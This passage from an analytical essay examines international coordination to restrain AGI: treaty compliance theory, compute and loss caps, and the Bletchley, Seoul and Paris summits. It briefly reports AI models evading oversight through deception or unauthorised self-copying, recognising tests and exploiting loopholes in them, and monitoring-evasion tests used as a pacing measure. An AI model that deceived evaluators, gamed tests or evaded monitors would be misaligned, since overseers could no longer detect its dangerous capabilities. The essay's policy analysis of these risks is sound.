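Once cheating is worth more than 19 times the treaty's benefit per period, the threat to return to the old tariffs cannot sustain the treaty, though the exact figures depend on the made-up payoffs. States would then need to threaten something else, and Downs lists fines, withdrawing diplomats and stalling talks on another subject. In a set of environmental agreements among several countries, he found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement. That fits the model, though states might also add enforcement to the agreements they already care most about.

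AGI is probably a harder case than tariffs. The model assumes the game continues, so the victim can punish the cheat later. A developer that expects AGI to decide the contest permanently has little reason to fear later punishment. To deter that developer, others would have to detect a forbidden training run and stop it before it finished.

### The managerial school

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes led what is often called the managerial school, which Downs and colleagues were answering. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, but say the same of the opposite assumption, that states break agreements whenever it suits them. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, governments that lack the means to do what they promised, or social and economic changes outside governments'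 control. They also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, given its purpose.

If that is right, punishment is mostly irrelevant and may even break up an agreement that was working. Clearer rules, technical help, ways to settle disputes and, above all, openness about what everyone is doing would achieve more. A party that expects others to discover a violation has less to gain from it, even if nobody plans sanctions.

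The case of the oil tankers can support both sides. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were roughly three to thirty times the limit. Governments then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and shipowners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. For the managerial school, this shows the value of a rule that is easy to check. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance probably depended both on inspectors being able to see the tanks and on ports being able to detain ships.

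The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, is harder for the managerial school to explain. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan's violations were often secret and systematic, so vague wording can't explain them.

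The managerial view fits much current work on AI safety, such as shared testing methods, where a country is more likely to fail for lack of skilled staff than out of bad faith. It fits a limit on frontier development less well, because the leading companies would have strong reasons to exceed the limit. But Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. When such changes reduce the temptation to cheat, states can make deep agreements with little enforcement. If the heads of the leading labs became convinced that AGI would ruin whoever built it, a deal that looks hopeless today would be fairly easy to keep.

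### How legal an agreement is

News reports often treat "legally binding" as the test of a serious agreement. In a 2000 article, "The Concept of Legalization", Kenneth Abbott, Keohane and three colleagues broke the idea into three measures that can vary separately:

- Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound.
- Precision is how exactly the rules define what they must do.
- Delegation is how much authority outsiders, such as a court or an inspectorate, have to interpret and apply the rules.

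The companies promised at Seoul to hold back models that are too risky. The promise is quite precise about what a company must do but much less precise about when, since each company sets its own risk thresholds. It carries almost no legal obligation, and no outside body has the authority to rule that a company has crossed a threshold.

None of this measures depth, since a treaty with exact rules, a court and heavy fines can forbid something that nobody wants to do. The mutual pause that Grace imagined among four lab leaders might have no legal force, but if it stopped their largest projects for six months, it would be deeper than any AI agreement so far. It would also be fragile, because each leader could rely only on the others' word and whatever they could find out about one another's data centres.

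### A four-part test

These ideas give a standard for judging any summit, institute or promise. An arrangement counts as coordination to restrain AGI to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- **Adjustment to others.** At least one party changes course because of what another party does, promises or demands. A lab that slows down entirely for its own reasons may be acting well, but it is not coordinating.
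- **Frontier development as the object.** The change affects whether, when or how fast somebody builds or deploys frontier AI. Governments could make large sacrifices to label AI-generated pictures and leave AGI exactly where it was.
- **Depth.** The parties do noticeably less, or do it later, than they would have done without the arrangement.
- **Something that holds the parties to the deal.** This can be a law, an inspector, a threat to resume if others resume, or the loss of something valuable, such as access to chips. If the parties no longer want to cheat, reliable information about one another may be enough.

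Deals vary by degree, both in depth and in how strongly the parties are held to them, and there is no natural threshold for how long a delay must be to count. A joint delay of two weeks would meet all four conditions but do very little, so anyone who wants to score the forecast should choose a minimum length beforehand, such as six months.

The test is somewhat wider than the limits claim, which concerns binding limits. An informal pause that rivals monitored and mostly kept could pass. Such a pause would refute the general view that states and companies will not jointly hold back, but it would not refute the narrower prediction that they won't accept a legal duty to do so, or Byrnes's forecast about regulation.

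### A cap on training compute

Many proposals for limiting AI would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Suppose two labs each plan a training run of 3×10²⁶ operations, and their governments negotiate a cap.

A cap of 10²⁷ changes neither plan, so the labs comply fully, and a count of violations would make the treaty look very successful. The treaty may also score highly on obligation, precision and delegation if it provides for inspectors and fines. But although it concerns frontier development, its depth is zero because no lab has to change what it does.

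With a cap of 10²⁶, each lab has to cut its planned training run by two thirds. This creates a real incentive to cheat, because a lab that secretly keeps to its old plan will train with three times as much compute as a rival that complies. The stricter cap requires a larger change from what the labs would otherwise do, so it needs much stronger enforcement.

An agreement's depth can also change after it is signed. If the labs would otherwise have quadrupled their runs every year, they would have reached the cap of 10²⁷ after about ten months. After two years they would have planned runs of 4.8×10²⁷, and the cap would cut those by 79%. An agreement that doesn't limit anyone at first can therefore become a serious restraint, provided the parties don't raise the cap when it starts to limit their runs.

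Progress in algorithms, by contrast, weakens a cap on compute. If researchers find methods that get the same result from a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ operations will produce what 3×10²⁶ would have produced before. The labs would obey the stricter cap and still get the model they had wanted, so the agreement would have delayed that model only until the new methods arrived.

### Anthropic's December 2026 figures

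On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published information suggesting that even the stricter cap, 10²⁶ training operations, might restrain capability very little. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), responded to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the cap would not have affected them.

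The exceptions may matter most. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that methods that became available in 2026 let labs get the same results with about a third of the compute. If so, and if the first version of Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ operations, a lab could now build an equally good model with 10²⁶, just within the cap. On these guesses, the cap would allow models as good as that one but hold back better ones until algorithms improved again.

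The same cap could also restrain some companies more than others. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would restrict Anthropic less than its rivals, so they would have a reason to refuse it. McCandlish favours a lower figure, 10²⁵, as the threshold at which regulation of large developers should begin. Anthropic has proposed this since June 2026 because a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. The 10²⁵ threshold would determine which models the rules cover, but developers could still train above it.

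A cap on compute might do more if it also slowed the research that lets developers do more with the same compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and which of them various caps would have prevented. He concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically.

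backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements, because these rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a small cluster is enough, a secret project is easier to hide and a pause can't safely last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the really dangerous abilities require, which nobody has established.

### What else a limit could measure

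Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed common limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. A lower loss means better prediction, so each limit would be a loss that developers promise not to go below.

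Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but found that loss alone would stop the wrong models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
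| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It raised scores from 127 to 149 while the loss hardly changed. A limit on loss could therefore push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Small gaps in scores mean little because the tests were run under different conditions, but a 22-point gap among models with about the same loss is hard to dismiss.

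Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's do, so the same limit on loss per piece would mean different things at the two companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a lab could presumably stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, since such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals.

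In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute each company uses to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking how the compute is divided. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they say is most likely not enough to prevent disaster. Kaplan prefers combining a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would check the numbers.

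These proposals would also make it easier to judge how deep coordination goes. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that these numbers would probably shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. If the numbers did shift, outsiders could compare the figures from before and after an agreement, which would be far better evidence than a list of signatures. They would still have to estimate how much the figures would have changed without the agreement.

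### Is the test too strict?

A critic could object that this standard makes it hard to prove pessimists wrong. Governments may spend years building trust and institutions and then agree on a limit shortly before AGI. Until then, pessimists can say that none of this work counts as coordination, and if governments never agree on a limit, people may not survive to check the forecast.

The complaint is partly right, because a single pass-or-fail verdict would discard most of the evidence that arrives before a treaty. But an arrangement can meet some of the four conditions well before any treaty, and the standard does not require a worldwide halt or even a law. If one lab postponed a large training run because a rival had agreed to do the same, and let the rival's auditors check, pessimists should become noticeably less confident right away.

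Another complaint is that the test doesn't count groundwork. Limiting capability requires people who can measure it, and the disagreement between Kaplan and Pachocki shows how unsettled measurement still is. It also requires officials from rival countries who know and to some extent trust one another. Safety institutes and summits may supply both, and it seems unfair to fault them for not restraining AGI when they were never meant to.

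Groundwork is better treated as evidence about what will happen later. It can make a future limit more likely, but being able to measure a dangerous model does not by itself stop anyone from building it. Downs observes that young international bodies, such as the early Association of Southeast Asian Nations, often produce little more than statements of principle and places to negotiate, because mistrust is greatest at the beginning and such agreements give nobody much reason to cheat. Optimists and pessimists should both have expected AI diplomacy to begin this way, so its shallow first few years are only weak evidence for either view. But Downs also doubts that discussion and shared information alone reliably deepen shallow agreements, so optimists need some reason to think that AI agreements will deepen.

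## What states agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

Governments jointly issued the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit in November 2023, then a leaders' declaration and a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. China signed only the Bletchley Declaration. The ministerial statement comes closest to restraint, in a passage on risk thresholds that ministers hoped to turn into proposals within nine months.

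### Who signed

| Text | Date | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Had no invitation to the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign |

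China's absence from the leaders' text is weak evidence of its views, because the hosts invited it only to the ministerial meeting at both summits, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On the second day at Bletchley, the same ten countries and the EU that later signed the Seoul leaders' declaration planned, together with leading AI companies, to test new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

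The ministerial statement is a different case because China attended the ministers' sessions but did not sign. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at those sessions, while MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that it was not part of the agreement. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, praises China's participation but does not list it as a signatory or explain why. A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition, since Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. Still, the plan to work out thresholds included the United States but not China, the other leading AI power.

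### What the verbs commit them to

According to a US State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, the parties' intent, as shown by their language, determines whether a document is binding, whatever its title. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" to impose a duty, and the word appears in none of these three texts.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration affirm, welcome, note and encourage many things, but they use a stronger verb, "resolve", four times. They resolve to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a research network and keep up a dialogue. They come closest to restraint in the sentence on cooperation, where they promise to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "Act" could cover anything from publishing guidance to halting a training run, and each government decides for itself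 what is appropriate.

The signatories also say they will build "respective risk-based policies" and accept that their approaches may differ. The word "respective" matters because countries that each make their own policy don't have to adjust to one another, and cooperation in Keohane's sense requires that adjustment.

People at Bletchley discussed much stronger measures than the governments agreed to. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo. Participants raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". Britain published the summary as chair of the summit, not as its own policy, and no state signed it.

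On the second day at Bletchley, participants also discussed whether governments could presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, or test models early in their training. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants agreed to return to such ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. Neither Seoul text contains a presumption of danger or a plan to test models during training.

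The leaders' declaration from Seoul is weaker on extreme risk than the Bletchley Declaration. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders refer to a "broad range of risks" but never mention catastrophe, loss of control or thresholds. They "welcome" a statement of intent on safety science and "support" the new safety institutes. But they only "note" the promises AI companies made at the same summit, which in diplomatic usage means little more than acknowledging them.

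### The thresholds

The ministers went further a day later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. They said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

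The statement commits the ministers only to aim for proposals by February, for later consideration, not to agree on thresholds by then. A threshold of this kind marks where danger begins without setting out what must happen once a model crosses it. The developer could add safeguards and carry on, and the statement leaves open who would judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

In the UK government's press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies were to set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries were to set thresholds "where risks become severe". Companies had therefore promised to hold models back at levels they would choose themselves, but governments had planned only to measure risks. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the countries as setting "red lines", which suggests a prohibition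 that was not in the ministers' text.

The passage on thresholds has broad scope but little force. It applies to the design and development of frontier models as well as their deployment, so it covers systems that a company builds and uses only in-house, as an AGI might well be at first. An earlier paragraph, in which the ministers accept a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, would leave such systems out. If governments had agreed on thresholds and forbidden anyone to cross them, they would have had a binding limit on building AGI, or at least the outline of one.

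### Common knowledge

Declarations can still affect what governments do, and the best argument for this is that they can change what each government believes about the others. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Governments can privately agree about a danger without that agreement being common knowledge. Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the chance of doom at 60%, a level at which a player in Grace's model does best to copy its rival. If each thinks the other regards the danger as a fantasy, each expects the other to build, so both build. If they had acknowledged the danger in front of each other, they might have held off.

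Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), calls the Bletchley summit unique in taking seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that companies might succeed in building AGI. He also commends Britain for bringing the United States and China into the same discussions, which he hopes others can build on. But the declaration that the American and Chinese governments signed refers to a "potential" for catastrophic harm without giving a probability, so a government that put the chance at 1% and one that put it at 60% could both sign it. In Grace's model, with her original payoffs, a player that puts the chance at 1% builds regardless of what its rival does. The summit made it common knowledge that governments admit disaster is possible, but not that they would rather stop than race.

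A series of summits may be worth more than any text it produces. Regular meetings let governments ask one another what has happened since the last one, and they create deadlines. Ministers in Seoul, for example, tied their thresholds to the Paris summit. But each new host can also change the agenda. South Korea added "innovation" and "inclusivity", and CSIS finds some merit in the criticism that this diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the Paris text that leaked nine months later as "bereft of firm commitments".

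### Cheap talk

Sceptics reply that signing cost nothing. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it costs the speaker nothing and binds nobody. Such messages can still be informative, depending on what the speaker stands to gain. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin described two tests in their 1996 article "Cheap Talk". Would the speaker want to keep its word if the listener believed it? And would a speaker who planned to do something else have a reason to send a different message? The answers differ among the games from the previous section:

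| Game | Message | Would a believed speaker keep its word? | Would an insincere speaker say something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a format for accident reports | "We will use format A" | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma between two labs | "We will hold back" | No | No |
| Grace's race with a 50% chance of doom | "We will hold back" | Yes | No |

A government that plans to use format B has no reason to announce format A, because nobody else could then read its reports. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lab's promise to hold back isn't credible, because if it persuades its rival to hold back, it gains by breaking the promise.

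The last row is the interesting one for AGI. If the rival believes the promise and holds back, the speaker gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by building, so it wants to keep its word. But a government that secretly intends to build also wants its rival to stop, because it then gets −1 instead of −6, so it would make the same promise. Talk can help two honest governments settle on the better outcome, but neither can tell from talk alone whether the other is honest. To show that, a government has to do something a dishonest one would be reluctant to do, such as letting inspectors into its data centres.

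No government at Bletchley promised to restrain AI development. The governments described a danger, and one that didn't believe in it could have signed just to be included in the discussions. Signatures are still some evidence of what governments believed, because governments sometimes refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did at Paris. Signing also gives a government's critics a statement to quote against it. Later spending is better evidence of belief, and within months several governments had funded safety institutes.

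### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley, including China, also agreed to support a regular scientific report, which Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without producing new findings or recommending policy. An interim version came out in time for Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, with a team of 96 experts, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

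The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier, including loss of control. It found that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A Seoul threshold that depends on such tests might therefore miss the models it is meant to catch. According to the report, AI agents could also reliably do some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and at that pace an annual report is out of date within months.

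Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members of the advisory panel for Bengio's report, but governments were not asked to approve the report itself. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the independent writers had full discretion over the content. Mila compares the report to the work of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the conclusions hard to disown later. Not needing approval gave Bengio's team independence, but it also lets China praise the report without accepting any particular statement in it.

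Two governments could accept all the findings reported by Bengio and colleagues and still disagree about restraint. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The two governments could resolve this dilemma in opposite ways. After reading the chapter on AI's use in cyberattacks, one may seek limits while the other tries to get the capability first, as the racing claim predicts.

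Shared facts would help negotiators who already wanted a limit, since they could argue about terms instead of whether the danger exists, but shared facts do not make negotiators want a limit. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published its preliminary report in 2026. The panel also makes no policy recommendations, which according to Mila is meant to keep its work from becoming politicised.

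### The four-part test and the pessimists' claims

None of the three texts amounts to coordination to restrain AGI:

| | Adjustment to others | Frontier development as the object | Depth | Something that holds parties to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No: each country makes its own policy | Partly: about frontier AI, but mainly the study of its risks | None | Only the next summit |
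| Seoul Declaration | No | Barely | None | Only the next summit |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Planned: joint work on thresholds | Yes | None so far | A target date, with no penalty for missing it |

The depth column is decisive. The summits probably led governments to do more research and testing, but none of the texts required a developer to delay, shrink or cancel a training run. The ministerial statement comes closest because governments could later have given its thresholds depth by attaching a rule to them.

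The summits are strong evidence against the claim that governments would ignore the dangers of frontier AI until it was too late. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, ministers from rival powers spent two days at Bletchley discussing those dangers. Six months later in Seoul, 27 governments named a model copying itself without permission as a severe risk. Whether this attention came early enough depends on when AGI arrives.

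This does little to support or weaken the limits claim, because shallow early agreements are consistent with both views. The idea of a pause was respectable enough to discuss at a minister's roundtable at Bletchley, but governments were far from agreeing to one, since nothing they signed mentions it.

The summits provide even less evidence about racing and containment. The signatories at Bletchley favoured a "pro-innovation" approach, which is different from the fearful race Yudkowsky described. Teo's roundtable did recognise Yudkowsky's containment problem, concluding that restrictions would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. If governments had agreed on the thresholds by February 2025 and said what a developer must do on reaching one, that could have provided the first real evidence on the limits claim.

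## The Paris summit and the American refusal to sign

The Paris summit ran on 10 and 11 February 2025. By its end, about 60 governments and regional bodies had signed a statement, but the United States and Britain had refused. The statement contained none of the risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. Although the refusals dominated the news, the loss of the thresholds is probably better evidence for the limits claim, and most of the governments that dropped them signed the statement.

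### From safety to action

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and "action" mostly meant getting people to use AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from about 30 countries. The French summit hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder but helped France attract investors. A month beforehand, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, described five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was one part of the trust track.

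President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion European plan, three quarters of it from companies and investors. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford thought the main outcome was a successful fundraising campaign for France, though nobody knew how many years the money would cover.

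Extreme risk had little place in the official programme. Banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risk as science fiction. The organisers allotted a back room to Bengio's safety report, published 12 days earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at events participants had hastily arranged themselves.

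Some people welcomed the change. An article published by eTrade for all called Paris a success that rebalanced a debate too focused on risk. That view is reasonable if you think extreme risk is remote, but it implies that the summits were no longer mainly about the danger that might justify restraint.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance spoke on the second day, three weeks after becoming vice president. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI's development now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He promised that the Trump administration would keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States, running on American chips.

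Vance did leave some room for cooperation. He wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". His examples of bad rules were European laws on online content and personal data, neither of which limits how capable a model can be. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a quarrel with Europe. Someone could agree with Vance about those laws and still want a limit on AGI. Wildeford agreed with him about excessive regulation but thought he was wishing the risks away.

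Vance's speech only partly fits Yudkowsky's prediction that fear of AI would drive governments to race. For most of his 15 minutes Vance sounded enthusiastic, even saying that AI would never replace human beings. Near the end, he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones, and that holding back on AI would endanger what the American founders began. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, because it treats the danger as a reason to develop AI first. But Vance was talking about bad people using AI, not about AI that escapes everyone's control.

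In Grace's model with a 50% chance of doom, no player gains by telling its rival that it will build, because the rival then builds too. A government that announces that it will build probably thinks the danger is much smaller than 50%. This inference is imperfect because Vance was also speaking to voters and investors, but his speech is better evidence about American policy than the missing signature.

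### The statement and its signatories

The statement is 799 words long, by Deccan Herald's count. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories set out six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability, and jobs. They announce a platform for public-interest AI and welcome an observatory on AI's energy use. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They use the word "risks" only when discussing "information integrity". They never mention catastrophe or loss of control, and nothing in the text would require anyone to change how they develop frontier AI.

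Vance's speech did not weaken the text, because governments had settled the wording before they met. EU member states approved it as a non-binding instrument on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and Transformer found the final version identical to a draft it had leaked the week before.

The Canadian list has 60 signatories, CSIS counted 61, and Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported "more than 60". Of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris, including China. The six missing from the list are the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes several Bletchley countries as having refused, though a country can be absent from the list for other reasons.

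### Why the two governments refused

A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed because the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington's lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

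The American reasons are less clear, because Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. CSIS reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the *Times* reported that Washington had insisted on a text without existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, it got at most one of the three, since the statement omits existential risk but cites the UN General Assembly twice and makes sustainability a priority. The French organisers had their own reasons for leaving out existential risk, so American pressure may have made no difference.

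Some of the people most worried about AGI also wanted governments to refuse to sign. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Wildeford was glad that the two governments didn't sign. People refused, or urged refusal, for such different reasons that a government's refusal to sign is weak evidence of its view of restraint.

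### What happened to the thresholds

After Seoul, the UK government described the ministers' plan to set risk thresholds as an important first step towards global standards for specific AI risks. Before Paris, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed that governments start setting the thresholds together at the summit. The Paris summit statement contains no thresholds, no report on progress and no new date for setting them. Transformer concluded that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises entirely.

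The American refusal can't explain this. Of the 27 countries in the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, 21, including France, signed the Paris statement. They could have continued the plan without the United States, at least on paper. The plan may have lost priority even before the summit. When Dennis and colleagues listed the past commitments that most needed an update in Paris, they chose the companies' safety frameworks, Bengio's report and the network of safety institutes, but not the governments' own thresholds.

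The ministers had never named anyone to draft the proposals, and the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was immature, so the governments more likely neglected the task than decided to reject thresholds. Still, the task was modest and it lapsed without any government having to argue against it, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped that declarations would gradually lead to limits.

### The pessimists' argument from the refusal

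The usual pessimistic argument starts from the American signature instead. It has three premises:

1. The country with most of the leading AI companies would not sign even a text that cost it nothing.
2. A change of government was enough to reverse the country's course, since the United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul.
3. A government that refuses a free promise is even less likely to accept an expensive one.

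If these are true, a binding limit looks less likely after Paris than before it.

The statement put no limits on AI development, but signing it would have hurt the Trump administration politically at home. The administration had criticised international organisations in general and withdrawn from several, and signing would have meant endorsing gender equality, linguistic diversity and the UN's development goals as part of AI policy. The statement offered nothing in return, such as a promise of restraint from China. The refusal shows that the administration would not accept the political damage of signing this particular text.

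An American election explains only part of the reversal in Paris. Macron was president both when France signed at Bletchley and when he changed the summit's direction. Britain had changed its governing party since Bletchley, but its new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still said that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic". If France changed course to attract investment, pessimists have a stronger case than the one about elections, because every government wants investment and will still want it after the next vote.

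Changes of government can also help restraint. Suppose each of the next three American presidential terms has an even chance of producing a government that favours a limit on AGI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 7 in 8, while the chance that all three do is 1 in 8. A limit could then probably be agreed at some point, but would have trouble lasting. Real terms are not independent, and withdrawing from a treaty is harder than declining to sign a statement. Even so, instability is a stronger reason to doubt that a limit would last than to doubt that one could be agreed.

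A government that refuses an undemanding promise may still accept a more demanding one. The US Senate rejected membership of the League of Nations in 1919 and again in 1920, but the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. League membership required a general commitment to other countries' security, whereas the naval treaty limited rivals' warships in exchange for limits on America's own. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly thinks a narrow agreement on the most advanced AI models would threaten Vance's programme less than regulation of the whole economy, and so might win American support more easily.

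His argument works better for shared testing and security than for a limit on building AGI. Vance had promised American leadership in the most powerful systems, and a limit would apply to those systems. The pessimists' conclusion may well be right about the administration of February 2025, but the evidence for it is what Vance said about restricting development.

### The argument on the other side

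Critics of this pessimism argue that the United States did not reject any restraint by refusing to sign, because the statement set no limits. They also point out that Britain complained the statement contained too little on governance and national security, that China signed it, and that technical cooperation continued.

The Paris statement sets no limits, which is the critics' best point. China's signature is therefore almost no evidence of restraint. China had stayed out of the Seoul ministerial statement, which included a plan for thresholds, and then signed the Paris statement, which had no such plan. Its signature shows that it wanted to be part of the discussion. That is useful for diplomacy, but it would also suit a government that intended to build AGI as fast as it could.

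Technical cooperation on safety survived the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the British and American institutes were still working together, and he expected them to bring in other allies later. This barely weakens the claim about limits, because the pessimists had never predicted that governments would stop studying AI together.

Britain's explanation is harder to judge from Paris alone. It said it wanted a more substantial text. If that was the reason, its refusal counts slightly in favour of coordination. Britain had a chance to apply the same standard a year later in New Delhi.

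### If the United States had signed

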